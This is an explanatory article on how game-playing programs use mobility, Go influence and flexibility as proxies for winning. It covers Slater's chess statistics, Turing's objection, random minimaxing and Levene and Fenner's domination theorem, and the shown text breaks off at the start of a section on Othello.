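# Mobility, influence and flexibility as proxies for winning in game-playing programs

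## What are mobility, influence and flexibility, and why do game programs measure them?

Mobility is the number of moves available to a player in a board game, or the difference between the two players' numbers. Programmers have used it as a proxy for winning since the first designs for chess programs, around 1950, because a computer can calculate it from the board but cannot calculate who will win. In Go, influence is the effect of stones on nearby points that nobody yet owns, and programmers have used it in much the same way. Flexibility is a looser idea. A flexible position gives a player many useful ways to continue, including some that counting the currently available moves would miss.

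These measures are relevant to a wider claim about option preservation, which means choosing actions that keep many later states reachable. The claim is that option preservation is a convergent strategy, one that is useful for almost any final goal.

### Why programs need a proxy

In principle, a computer could play chess perfectly by examining every possible game to its end and then working backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows why this is impractical. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10^120. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A look-up table with the right move for every position is also impractical, because chess has roughly 10^43 positions.

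Go is far larger. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2026) estimates that a typical Go position has around 250 possible moves and that the game has 10^170 positions.

Othello is barely small enough for a computer to solve. A position has about ten legal moves, and the game has about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, after a search of some 1.5 × 10^18 positions. Even this search relied on a proxy. Takizawa adapted an existing Othello program, Edax, and used its estimates of which side was ahead to decide which positions the proof had to cover. Some positions that looked lopsided took surprisingly long to solve, and Takizawa suspects that Edax's estimates contain large, systematic errors for positions that rarely arise in real games. Chess remains unsolved, and Takizawa thinks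 that solving it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

### Game trees, minimax and evaluation functions

A game tree is a diagram of possible play. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and the positions where the search stops are the leaves. A ply is one move by one player, so a two-ply search covers the program's move and the opponent's reply.

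Suppose the program can choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, called leaves, with higher numbers better for the program. An example in Plaat gives three leaves scores of 3, 6 and 2 but has no number for the other, which is set to 9 here.

| Program's move | Leaf after first reply | Leaf after second reply | Value of the move |
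|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Minimax search assumes that each side picks the move best for itself, and it passes the resulting scores back up the tree. The opponent wants a low score, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, and the program plays A. B leads to the highest leaf and has the better average, but neither helps because the opponent chooses the reply.

Plaat can leave the fourth leaf blank because its score makes no difference. The 2 means that B is worth at most 2, and A already guarantees 3. Skipping such leaves is called alpha-beta pruning. At best, it cuts a tree of a million leaves to about a thousand, which lets a program look twice as many plies ahead for the same work, though still far short of the end of a chess game.

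The leaf scores come from an evaluation function: a formula or network that scores a position without playing it to the end. For a few games an exact one exists. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, some binary arithmetic on the piles shows who will win. Nobody has found anything comparable for chess, so Shannon proposed an approximation:

score = material + 0.1 × mobility − 0.5 × weak pawns

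Each term is White's figure minus Black's. For material, a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. Mobility, the number of legal moves, gets only a small weight. The formula also counts doubled, backward and isolated pawns as weak, and Shannon left room for further terms. He offered the formula only as an illustration. He thought that such principles had "a kind of statistical validity" and that a counterexample to almost any of them could probably be found.

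The formula also misleads in the middle of an exchange. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for one ply. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on a chess program that taught itself to evaluate positions, gives a similar example. The search stops just after a queen takes a pawn, so the score shows a pawn won, but on the next ply another pawn captures the queen. Programs therefore follow captures to a quiet position before they apply the evaluation function.

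Search therefore handles what happens soon, and the evaluation function handles effects likely to outlast the search. Shannon listed mobility among those lasting effects, alongside a group of features under the heading "Commitments, attacks and options". A commitment is a piece that must stay to guard another, and an option is an attack that lets a player exchange pieces if he wishes. So his 1950 design already included a rough notion of flexibility, separate from the count of moves.

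Shannon set his weights by judgement. The main alternative today is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. Plaat traces the success of self-play to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed around 1992. Its neural network began with random weights, so its first games were random. At each turn, the program chose the move for which the network predicted the best outcome, then adjusted the network to bring its evaluations of the previous and new positions closer together. With only the raw board as input, the program reached the level of an intermediate human player.

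AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), also started from random play and knew only the rules. Within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. Such programs are useful for studying mobility because nobody writes a mobility term into a self-taught network. Any trace of mobility found there is therefore more independent evidence that mobility matters than a term in a formula, which reflects what the programmer already believed.

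### The rules of the three games

In chess, each type of piece moves in its own way across a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it follows the piece's pattern and does not leave the player's king open to capture. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can stop. If a player has no legal move but his king is not under attack, the game is a draw by stalemate.

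Othello players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight, unbroken line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to his own colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

In Go, players place stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Each player tries to surround more empty points than the opponent. Nearly every empty point is a legal move for both players, so they have almost the same number of legal moves. Counting those moves is therefore very little help in judging who is ahead, and a Go program needs some other measure of a player's prospects.

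### Ways of counting moves

"The number of moves available" turns out to allow several readings, and programs have used most of them:

- The plainest count is of legal moves, as in Shannon's formula.
- A program can save time by counting pseudo-legal moves, which ignore the danger to the mover's own king. It can also count the squares that a player's pieces attack, or only the distinct squares, so that two rooks aimed at one square add one and not two. Dap Hartmann, who analysed 60,177 positions from grandmaster games, reports that all four counts correlate highly.
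- A safe-move count leaves out moves that would lose the piece. In Stockfish, the strongest chess program of 2015 by Lai's account, a queen earned no credit for reaching a square where an enemy bishop, knight or rook could take it.
- *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021), a study of scoring rules across many games, uses both the number of legal moves and the number with distinct destinations. It labels the second count "influence", a sense of the word unrelated to Go.
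- A learning program can also compare moves over a whole game. In *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), the final reward depends on the ratio between the average numbers of moves that the two players had per turn.

A programmer must also decide how to compare the two sides' mobility. Shannon subtracted one side's number of moves from the other's. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Mobility*, two early programs, Freedom and Papa, divided instead and used the ratio as the main term in their evaluation. The choice matters most when moves are scarce. If one side has 40 moves and the other has 30, the difference is 10 and the ratio is about 1.3. If they have 12 and 2, the difference is still 10, but the ratio is 6.

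All these counts describe moves that exist now or existed earlier. Potential mobility covers features likely to yield moves later, even if they yield none now. For example, a bishop shut in behind its own pawn may have no moves now but a long diagonal once the pawn advances. The chess writer Dan Heisman, whose scheme the Chessprogramming Wiki summarises, separates actual from potential mobility in this way and lists mobility and flexibility as different concepts. The two can differ, as in an example from Shannon's paper where a white rook on e1 must stay on the back rank because Black threatens mate there. The rook may have a whole file of legal moves, but every one loses the game, so White's flexibility is low even though the rook's mobility is high.

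### Secure gains and flexible positions

A player often has to choose between a lasting gain and a position with more options. In chess, a white knight on c4 might be able either to capture an undefended pawn on a5, at the edge of the board, or to move to e5, near the centre. The capture permanently removes the pawn and puts White a pawn ahead. Moving to e5 lets the knight reach up to eight squares, compared with at most four from a5, but this is useful only while the knight stays on e5 and has good squares to go to.

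In Othello, a disc in a corner is a secure gain. The opponent can't place discs on both sides of it in any line, so it can never be flipped and will still count at the end. A player with few discs but twelve legal moves, facing an opponent with only three moves, has a less certain advantage. The opponent may yet flip every disc the player has, but the player can probably wait, while the opponent may soon run out of harmless moves.

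Go players describe the same choice in terms of territory and influence. Territory is the empty points that a player has securely surrounded. Suppose Black closes off ten points in a corner while White builds a wall of stones facing the open centre. Black has ten points of territory, and White has influence, which may turn into territory, help an attack or come to nothing. Go players call the wall thick if Black cannot easily attack it or cancel its effect. Thickness makes the influence more dependable but does not turn it into points.

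Programs can calculate influence numerically. According to GNU's documentation, influence in GNU Go weakens exponentially with distance from its source, and live stones block it. The program combines both colours' influence into a value between −1 and +1 for each point, which roughly represents the likelihood that the point will become one side's territory. GNU Go therefore treats influence as potential territory, a narrower concept than flexibility.

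### Three ways a proxy can relate to winning

A proxy can be the winning condition itself. Mobility is the winning condition in Amazons, a board game won by the last player able to move, and territory is the winning condition in Go. The disc count decides Othello, but only at the end, because the opponent may still flip most of the discs a player holds in mid-game. Mobility is not the winning condition in chess or Othello. A chess player with no legal moves loses if his king is under attack and draws if it is not, and an Othello player with no legal moves passes.

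A proxy may instead be a cause of winning. If an Othello player has three legal moves and each of them hands the opponent a corner, he must give up a corner because he has no other move. One additional harmless move would let him delay that loss by at least a turn.

The proxy may instead be a by-product of already standing better. A chess player who has won a rook will usually have more moves than before, because the extra rook can move. He may then win because of the rook, and the extra moves would be a symptom of his lead. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* grants that the usual measures of mobility correlate highly with good positions and with eventually winning, but disputes that mobility is fundamental. Both claims can be true, because a by-product can correlate with winning as closely as a cause does. Mobility can also be both a by-product and a cause, since some of the rook's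 extra moves may help the player win.

Whether mobility helps cause wins or is merely a by-product of an advantage hardly matters for predicting the winner, but it matters a great deal for choosing moves. A program chooses moves that score well on its evaluation function, so if mobility is merely a by-product, the program can increase its mobility without gaining the advantage that normally comes with it. In chess, for example, a player in check rarely has more than three or four legal replies, so a program that puts too much weight on reducing the opponent's moves is likely to give one pointless check after another and scatter its own pieces. A correlation alone is not enough to separate cause from by-product. Stronger evidence could come from comparing games in which neither side is ahead in material, or from changing the weight on mobility and counting how many more games the program wins.

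## Does the chess player with more available moves win more often?

In master games, the player with more legal moves wins more often, even when neither side is ahead in material. Eliot Slater, a British psychiatrist, reported this in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), which he presented at a London conference on information theory that September. Shannon had listed fifteen features for a chess computer to evaluate. Slater hoped three would be enough: material, pawn structure and a "functional" factor, which he thought was largely the same as mobility.

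His games came from five tournaments (St Petersburg 1914, New York 1916, London 1922, Hastings 1922 and Kecskemét 1927) and two matches, Capablanca against Alekhine in 1927 and Alekhine against Euwe, which the paper dates to 1933.

### Slater's figures

Slater first counted both players' legal moves throughout 78 arbitrarily chosen games that ended in a win by the 40th move. On average, the counts rose while the players were bringing out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The eventual winners consistently had more moves than the losers, and their lead grew. This is weak evidence on its own, because the sample contains only fairly quick wins and a player who is about to win quickly has often already captured material.

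His more useful comparison leaves out games in which either player was ahead in material at move 20. For the remaining games, he compared White's advantage in mobility, M, with the average result:

f(P) = (White's wins − Black's wins) / (all games, including draws)

A value of +1 means that White won every game, and 0 means that the two sides won equally often. The results lay close to a straight line:

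f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

The online text of the paper gives M as White's number of moves minus Black's, which can't be right. A single extra move would then put f(P) at about 1.74, when its maximum is 1. Slater also states that M runs from −1 to +1. The difference divided by the sum has those limits, so M was probably (White's moves − Black's moves) / (White's moves + Black's moves). That definition is an inference, but it gives sensible numbers:

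| White's moves | Black's moves | M | f(P) on Slater's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 35 | 28 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| 28 | 35 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| 23 | 33 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

With equal mobility White still does slightly better, presumably because White moves first. Slater also measured the value of a one-pawn lead at move 20, which was +0.27 when White had the extra pawn and −0.21 when Black had it. On this reading of M, White needed about seven extra available moves to match a one-pawn lead, and Black needed about ten. That makes each move worth between 0.10 and 0.14 of a pawn, close to the weight of 0.1 that Shannon had chosen by judgement.

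The line can only hold for ordinary positions, because with 38 moves against 11 it already predicts that White wins practically every game. It is also unclear how many games the line is based on. Slater writes that 98 of 350 games had a material lead by move 20, which would leave 252 level games, but he then gives the number of level games as 380. The Chessprogramming Wiki gives it as 350.

Slater also checked how well M predicts individual games, counting errors in points. If wins, draws and losses are equally common, random guessing gives 89 error points per hundred games. That figure fits a scoring system in which mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point and mistaking a win for a loss counts as two. Ranking the games by M at move 20 reduced the total to 63 points, and also taking material into account reduced it to 55.

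Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but no forecast made at move 20 could score near zero, because masters later spoil good positions. Slater used Alekhine's published notes on tournament games to estimate the effect of such mistakes at 40 points per hundred. If 40 is roughly the best that any forecast could do, mobility alone achieves about half of the possible improvement over random guessing.

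Slater then compared mobility with control of space, which he defined as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny the opponent for at least one move. The correlation was 0.83, and he concluded that the two concepts were nearly identical. That slightly overstates the similarity, since this correlation leaves about 31% of the variation in either measure unexplained by the other. He gave no figures for his claims that "development" (bringing pieces into play) largely amounts to gaining mobility and that the player with more mobility nearly always has the initiative.

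### Larger samples

Later researchers counted far more positions. In *The Notion of Mobility, and the Work of De Groot and Slater* (1987), Hartmann rescaled his figures from 60,177 grandmaster positions to compare them with Slater's and with those of Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist whose 1946 thesis later appeared in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978). He broadly confirmed the results of both. However, his sample is effectively smaller than 60,177, because all the positions from one game share the same result. A 40-move game contains about 80 positions, so the sample could come from some 750 games.

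Hartmann's wider project compared mobility with other features. According to Gomboc, Buro and Marsland's *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, he used 62,965 positions and found that material separated winners from losers best. All the other features together contributed about as much as material alone. Mobility was only one of those others, so its share was presumably well below material's.

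In *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023), the physicist Marc Barthelemy averaged the number of legal moves over 2,977 games from the 2021 World Rapid and Blitz Championships. The winners again generally ended up with more legal moves. White has more at the start, and in the games that Black won, Black caught up at about ply 30 (15 moves by each player).

Barthelemy suggests that winners have more moves either because they have more pieces or, at a high level, where the number of pieces is usually equal, because they have arranged them better. His averages do not separate these explanations, so they are weaker evidence about mobility itself than Slater's games with equal material, even though Barthelemy's sample is larger.

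### Turing's laundry objection

Slater concluded from his figures that a computer might play tolerable strategic chess if it took care of immediate tactics and otherwise tried to increase its lead in mobility over a series of moves. He speculated that the same principle applied to other contests, "from draughts to war".

Alan Turing objected in the discussion that followed, printed as *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. He accepted that mobility is a useful measure of who stands better in normal play, but not that a player should therefore aim to increase it. Someone could study men's laundry, he said, notice that successful men had more shirts washed, and conclude that anyone could succeed by having more shirts washed. That conclusion reverses cause and effect, since success leads to more laundry. Turing also pointed out that nobody can foresee mobility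 many moves ahead. A program following Slater's advice might therefore just maximize its mobility on the next move.

The statistician I. J. Good agreed that mobility was not enough, but his reason was that it ignores tactics. He wanted the machine to use something like mobility only in quiet positions, at the end of every forcing line. Slater accepted this restriction, but it does not answer Turing's objection, because a program could still favor worthless mobility in quiet positions.

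Slater took Turing to mean that strategic advantage causes mobility, and disagreed for three reasons. A mobility advantage usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage. Mobility is an essential part of what players call development. It also decides the game, because checkmate leaves the loser with no legal move.

The point about timing is the best of these, although Slater gave no figures for it in his reply. It counts against the idea that a visible advantage, such as an extra pawn, produces the extra moves. But mobility and winning could still have a common cause. A stronger player may have more available moves at move 20 because he handles openings well, and then win at move 45 because he also handles endings well, even if the extra moves didn't help him. Slater didn't adjust for the players' strength, so his figures can't rule this out.

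The fact that checkmate leaves a player with no legal moves is weaker evidence that mobility helps win games, because stalemate does the same and is only a draw. A player's mobility also doesn't have to shrink gradually before mate, since a player with 30 legal moves on one turn may have none on the next.

Another speaker, F. L. Stumpers, argued that Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had shown in the 1920s that mobility and space also bring responsibilities. In Alekhine's Defence, for example, Black spends several moves on one knight without gaining mobility. White gains space by chasing the knight with pawns, but then has to defend them. Slater replied that chess has fashions and that nobody had to regard this one as final.

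### Legal moves that are not real choices

A plain count treats every legal move as equally useful, which few players would accept. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, by Jan Eric Larsson, a computer scientist at Lund University, appeared in the same journal one issue after Hartmann's article. Larsson proposed definitions of mobility that he considered more useful than the standard ones. He also argued that an extensive "second-order" analysis of mobility would not justify the computing time.

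Other programmers have given some moves more weight than others when counting them. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the current consensus on mobility evaluation?* measured the value of different pieces and found that forward moves are typically worth twice as much as backward or sideways ones.

In a 1997 online discussion, *Mobility in evaluation functions*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, noted that grandmasters tend to talk about the "quality" of mobility, which is harder to explain than the quantity. A rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it) usually has more moves, and they are also better. Hyatt had tried scoring the mobility of every piece in Crafty, disliked the result and kept the score only for bishops.

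Hyatt agreed with Turing about cause and effect. He believed that winning a game leads to high mobility, and that a program would not play well just because it maximised mobility. He presented this as opinion, and it is probably incomplete, because extra moves can help even a program that scores positions at random, an effect called random minimaxing.

Barthelemy measured how much choice a player really has by using Stockfish to score the best and second-best moves in a position and taking the difference, Δ. A small Δ means the player has at least two good ways to continue, while a large Δ means only one move will do. Sometimes the reason for a large Δ is trivial, as when a player has to recapture a piece, but Barthelemy also found "tipping points" with no such obvious explanation.

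In the second game of the 2023 world championship match between Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi, Ding's best 13th move was to capture a pawn, which Stockfish scored at +19 hundredths of a pawn. The second-best move scored −58, so the gap between them, Δ, was 77, compared with a typical value of about 10. Ding played a different pawn move that scored −65, and he went on to lose. Counting his legal moves would not have shown that only one of them kept him ahead.

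Such moments are fairly common. Barthelemy examined about 100 games between people and about 100 between programs, excluding exchanges. In both groups, the frequency of gaps of size Δ fell roughly in proportion to Δ^−1.84. If that rule holds across the range, gaps above 100 are about one-seventh as common as gaps above 10. *Fragility of Chess positions* (2024) links turning points to how quickly material, pawn structure and control of squares can change, often within a few moves, and a lead in mobility can disappear just as quickly.

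### How to separate cause from by-product

A single game can seem to show that mobility causes wins. Barthelemy discusses one from the 2022 Chess Olympiad in which Van Foreest, playing Black against Mchedlishvili, gave up a rook for a knight. He lost two points of material on Shannon's scale, but the exchange opened a long diagonal for his bishop, and his number of legal moves overtook White's. Stockfish's evaluation shifted in Black's favor, and Black won.

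His extra moves did not come from extra material. But the recapture also gave Black a passed pawn in the centre, meaning one that no enemy pawn could block or capture on its way to promotion. Another pawn protected it, and Black also had attacking chances against White's king. We can't tell from this game alone how much of the win was due to mobility.

A better statistical study would compare games that match in material, pawn structure, king safety and player strength, but the researcher could still overlook a relevant difference. An experiment would address this by assigning mobility at random. The experimenter would collect positions in which two sensible moves lead to the same material and pawn structure but different mobility, choose one of the moves at random, and have two copies of the same program finish the game. If the more mobile side won more often over thousands of games, differences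 in skill could not be the reason. Mobility still might not be the cause, because a move that adds mobility often has another benefit, such as bringing a piece nearer the centre.

Turing objected to the policy of aiming at mobility. A more direct test of that policy is to have two copies of a program, one with a mobility term and one without, play each other from the same openings with each colour. King recalled reading that Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist, had put the value of such a term at "about a ply", meaning that the program with the term would score quite well against a copy that lacked it but searched one ply deeper.

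King had doubts about that figure after trying his own program, Francesca, with and without the mobility term. Francesca still lost games with the term, but they were more fun to watch than the games without it, which opponents often won by slowly restricting its pieces. Another programmer, Valavan Manohararajah, had removed the mobility terms for rooks and queens from his program, Rajah, after finding that some of its very odd moves were maximising mobility. King replied that odd moves are not always bad and that, as a player of modest strength, he found it hard to tell which ones were.

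He had also run both versions of Francesca on BT2450, a standard set of test positions, and found practically no difference between them. This is weak evidence against mobility, because a program can find the best move in a test position and still let an opponent gradually restrict its pieces over a whole game.

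## Why would extra moves help a player who cannot judge the position?

Each extra move is another chance that something good will turn up later. A program that looks ahead benefits from those chances even if it scores positions at random. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) showed this with a chess program that gave every leaf a random number and chose its move by minimax. With a one-ply search, the program played random moves, but its strength rose rapidly when it searched deeper. Hyatt later named this the Beal effect.

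### Random scores against zeros

A deeper search can find checkmates further ahead, an advantage unrelated to mobility. A contributor to the online discussion *Questions for the Stockfish team* raised this objection about a program that gave positions random scores. The contributor thought the program could win only by stumbling on a forced mate, so it might as well score every position as zero, and observed that it quickly threw away material.

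The two players in Beal and Smith's experiment differed only in whether they gave unfinished positions random scores or zeros. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, both searched to the same depth and recognised the same mates, and the player using zeros chose at random between tied moves. The side with more material won any game that reached 200 moves, but few lasted that long.

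In *random evaluation perturbation factor*, a discussion with Althoff and Claessens, Isenberg said that the player without random scores lost badly and did worse as the search got deeper. The wiki also reports that a five-ply search won all of 100 games against a random player, but it is unclear whether the winner used random scores or zeros. If it used zeros, the result shows only that seeing mates helps.

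Beal and Smith then had both players count material. One player also added a random number worth less than a pawn to each leaf, which could decide between leaves with equal material. At five plies, this player scored 63% against the other. When both players followed captures to a quiet position before counting material, the player with the random number scored 97%.

The 97% result is the best evidence here that mobility has some value apart from material. Mobility and material are hard to separate in the original experiment, because a program that favours having many moves will tend to keep its queen. In the later experiment, both players already counted the queen's value. The improvement from 63% to 97% also fits I. J. Good's advice to use mobility only at the end of forcing lines. But the opponent had no positional knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how much mobility would add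 to a good chess program.

### The best of several random numbers

Suppose that each leaf's score is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chance that one score is below x is x, so the chance that all n scores are below x is x^n. The average value of the highest score is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − x^n) dx = n/(n + 1)

By symmetry, the lowest of n scores averages 1/(n + 1). The player gets the highest score when the player chooses among the n leaves, and the lowest when the opponent does.

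| Number of choices | Average if the player chooses | Average if the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.024 |

More choices always help the player who has them, but each extra choice helps less than the one before. Going from 2 choices to 4 adds 0.133 to the player's average, while going from 20 to 40 adds only 0.023.

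In a two-ply search with random leaf scores, suppose the program can play move A, which leaves the opponent two replies, or move B, which leaves four. The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth the lowest score under it. The lowest of all six scores is equally likely to be at any leaf, so it falls under B four times in six, making B worth less than A. Random minimaxing therefore chooses A two times in three, even though the scores contain no information about chess.

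If move A leaves the opponent a replies and move B leaves b, the program chooses A with probability b/(a + b). This probability depends on the ratio of a to b, not their difference. The program chooses a move that leaves 20 replies over one that leaves 40 just as often as it chooses 2 over 4, but it chooses 30 over 31 only 51% of the time.

The preference can be very strong when one move is unusually restrictive. For example, a position might have 30 legal moves, one of which gives check and leaves the opponent three replies, while each of the others leaves 30. A one-ply random search plays the check one time in 30. A two-ply search plays it about 68% of the time, whether or not it is a good move.

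In *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values*, Levene and Fenner (1995) used this preference to compare one-ply and two-ply searches in chess. They proved that the two-ply search is stronger, assuming that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choice. They conjectured, but did not prove, a similar result for deeper searches.

### The domination theorem

In a three-ply search, the program's own later choices also matter. It should choose a move that leaves the opponent few replies and itself many moves after each reply. *The effect of mobility on minimaxing of game trees* (Levene and Fenner, 2001) proves a theorem extending this to searches of any depth.

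The theorem assumes that the tree below each candidate move is level-regular, meaning that all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. That number can differ from one candidate move's tree to another's. Leaf scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to α.

Suppose White is choosing between two moves. One dominates the other if, at every depth the search reaches beyond them:

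- Black has no more choices after the dominating move than after the other move, whenever it is Black's turn;
- White has no fewer choices after the dominating move than after the other move, whenever it is White's turn.

Domination is strict if at least one of these numbers differs. According to the theorem, a dominating move is at least as likely to receive the best score as the move it dominates, and more likely if the domination is strict.

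Every leaf of the search tree has the same chance of a high score. When White is to move, more choices make a high maximum more likely, and when Black is to move, fewer choices make a very low minimum less likely. Both changes improve the score that the search passes up to the next level, and taking maximums or minimums at higher levels cannot reverse the improvement.

Levene and Fenner give an example with two moves, a and b. After a, Black has two replies, and White has three answers to each. After b, Black has three replies, and White has two answers to each. Both moves lead to six leaves, but a strictly dominates b. If the leaf scores can only be 1 or 2, a scores best with probability 3691/4096, or 90%, and b with probability 2283/4096, or 56%. The total exceeds 100% because the moves often tie. When scores are fine enough to make ties negligible, the program chooses a about 75% of the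 time.

Domination is sufficient for this preference but not necessary. Change the example so that b leaves Black only one reply, after which White still has two moves. Now b restricts Black more, but a gives White more choice, so neither dominates. The program still has a preference, and its direction depends on the scale:

| Possible scores | Probability that a gets the best score | Probability that b gets the best score |
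|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Any number between 0 and 1 | 45% | 55% |

Levene and Fenner found that b stays ahead for every α above 2. They left open what condition is both necessary and sufficient. They conjectured that, when α is large, the preference depends on the product of White's numbers of choices divided by a similar product for Black. The conjecture fits this example, where the ratio is 3/2 for a and 2/1 for b.

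Real chess trees are not level-regular. One reply may give check and leave White three moves, while another leaves 35. Levene and Fenner defend the assumption as an approximation that averages the number of moves at each depth. They name Go as a game that is nearly level-regular in practice, but the theorem is of little use there because the two players have almost the same number of moves.

### When looking deeper helps

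The domination theorem compares two moves within a single search. It does not show that a deeper search chooses better moves, because a move that dominates at one depth may not dominate at the next.

In the two-ply example, A left two replies and B left four. If a third ply shows that White has only two moves after each reply to A but eight after each reply to B, the probability of choosing A falls from 67% to about 17%. The extra ply helps if B is the better move, but it makes the program play much worse if A is a winning attack.

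Levene and Fenner therefore needed stronger conditions to show that deeper search helps. They call deeper search "beneficial" if it raises the probability of every good move relative to every bad one. Their proof that the deeper searcher wins more than half of the decisive games requires all of the following:

- Every move is either good or bad.
- In the extra plies, White has far more choices after good moves than after bad ones.
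- In the same plies, Black has far more choices after bad moves than after good ones.
- The search gets at least two plies deeper.
- The range of scores, α, is large enough.

Levene and Fenner call the first three conditions together the strong mobility assumption. The differences in choice must exceed certain thresholds, but good moves do not have to dominate bad ones. Levene and Fenner do not calculate these thresholds for any real game, although they expect them not to be excessively large.

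The proof needs two extra plies because both players must have a turn, so that White's choices can grow after good moves and Black's can grow after bad ones. Whether one extra ply could be enough remained an open problem. Even with two, the probability of choosing a good move may fall at first if that move's advantage in mobility lies beyond the search depth, and recover only when the search goes deeper.

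In a uniform tree, where every position has the same number of moves, random minimaxing is equally likely to choose any candidate move, however deep it searches. It can distinguish between moves only when some lead to more choices than others.

### From favoured moves to good moves

The theorem shows which moves the procedure favours, but it does not show that those moves are good. Levene and Fenner therefore add what they call the mobility assumption, that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts the player's own later choices. They consider this reasonable for many games, including chess and Othello, but do not prove it for any of them.

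The theorem cannot prove that extra moves help a player win, because it assumes a version of random minimaxing that gives random scores even to finished games, regardless of who won. If chess kept the same moves but the checkmated player won, the program would make every choice with the same probability as before, and the theorem would still hold. But a six-ply search that won 60% of its decisive games against a four-ply search in ordinary chess would lose 60% of them in the reversed game. The value of mobility therefore has to come from the rules of the particular game.

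For chess, the evidence is the match results, which partly answer Turing's laundry objection because a difference in skill cannot explain them. In Beal and Smith's matches, both players could judge positions only by counting material, and in the original experiment they could not do even that. The side with random scores won because its search favoured different moves. The theorem makes mobility the most plausible explanation for this preference, although the matches did not measure mobility separately from what comes with it, such as open lines or safer pieces.

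Levene and Fenner also describe their theorem as theoretical support for Hartmann's finding that grandmasters who win tend to have more moves available. The support is fairly weak, because the theorem would still hold if Hartmann had found the opposite. They also acknowledge that Hartmann counted moves one position at a time, while domination requires an advantage that lasts over several consecutive moves.

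In *An Answer*, a published exchange of letters (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Beal predicted that the effect would appear in "essentially all games that humans like to play". He expected Go to be a partial exception, in which random scores would need some help, such as a term for captured stones, but he had not tried it.

Beal also distinguished random minimaxing, which responds to the number of choices at every level of the tree, from a program that simply counts moves at the leaves, where the search stops. He suggested, but did not show, that random scores might therefore do better in very deep searches, even though counting moves seems more efficient. He also thought random scores could help programs that learn an unfamiliar game on their own, because the scores would give them some basis for choosing moves long before they could see the end of a game.

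### When leaf scores are correlated

The calculations so far treat each leaf's score as an independent random draw. In real evaluation functions the scores are correlated, because two positions that differ by one move usually have nearly the same material, pawn structure and king safety. An extra move is worth less if it leads to much the same result as an existing one.

For example, the best of 20 moves with independent scores has an average score of 0.952. If the moves instead form four groups of five, and all the moves in a group have the same score, the average is only 0.8, the same as for four independent moves. A player with 20 legal moves may therefore have only four real options, which is one reason why mobility and flexibility can differ.

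The preference weakens even more when the scores of all the leaves below a move are correlated. In the two-ply example, suppose a random component shared by all the leaves below a move accounts for nine-tenths of the range of scores, and the other tenth varies independently from leaf to leaf. The program then chooses the move with two replies about 51% of the time, compared with 67% when all scores are independent. If the shared component reflects something real, such as an extra rook, this is an improvement, because the rook now matters much more than a small difference in mobility. But it also means that search alone gives a program with a sensible evaluation function much less of a preference for mobility.

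Correlation has a separate benefit when the scores are informative but sometimes wrong. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) uses a simple model with a uniform tree, positions that are either won or lost, and a small, independent chance of error at each leaf. In this model, searching deeper makes the program's judgement slightly worse, because minimax picks out extreme scores and some of those are extreme by mistake. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* calls trees "pathological" when deeper search consistently leads to worse decisions.

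This puzzled researchers because deeper search almost always helped in practice. Beal made neighbouring positions in the model more likely to have the same true value, as they are in real games. Search then improves the program's judgement, and deeper search improves it more. Levene and Fenner suspect that uniform trees also contributed to the problem, and cite a result that trees with a randomly varying number of moves can avoid it.

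Random numbers can also help when there is no opponent to restrict. *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search* tests adding them to an existing evaluation function for SlideThree, a sliding-tile puzzle. This could considerably improve play, probably because the best of many slightly randomised scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, so the program favours moves that keep several promising continuations available. Without the random numbers, one promising continuation counts for as much as ten equally promising ones.

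## Why do strong Othello players prefer moves to discs?

A mid-game lead in discs means little in Othello, because the opponent can flip most of them back. Running out of safe moves does more lasting harm because it usually forces a player to give up a corner, and the opponent can then build up discs around it that nobody can ever flip. Strong players therefore try to keep more safe moves than the opponent, even if they hold very few discs for most of the game.

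### A lead of 32 discs to 2

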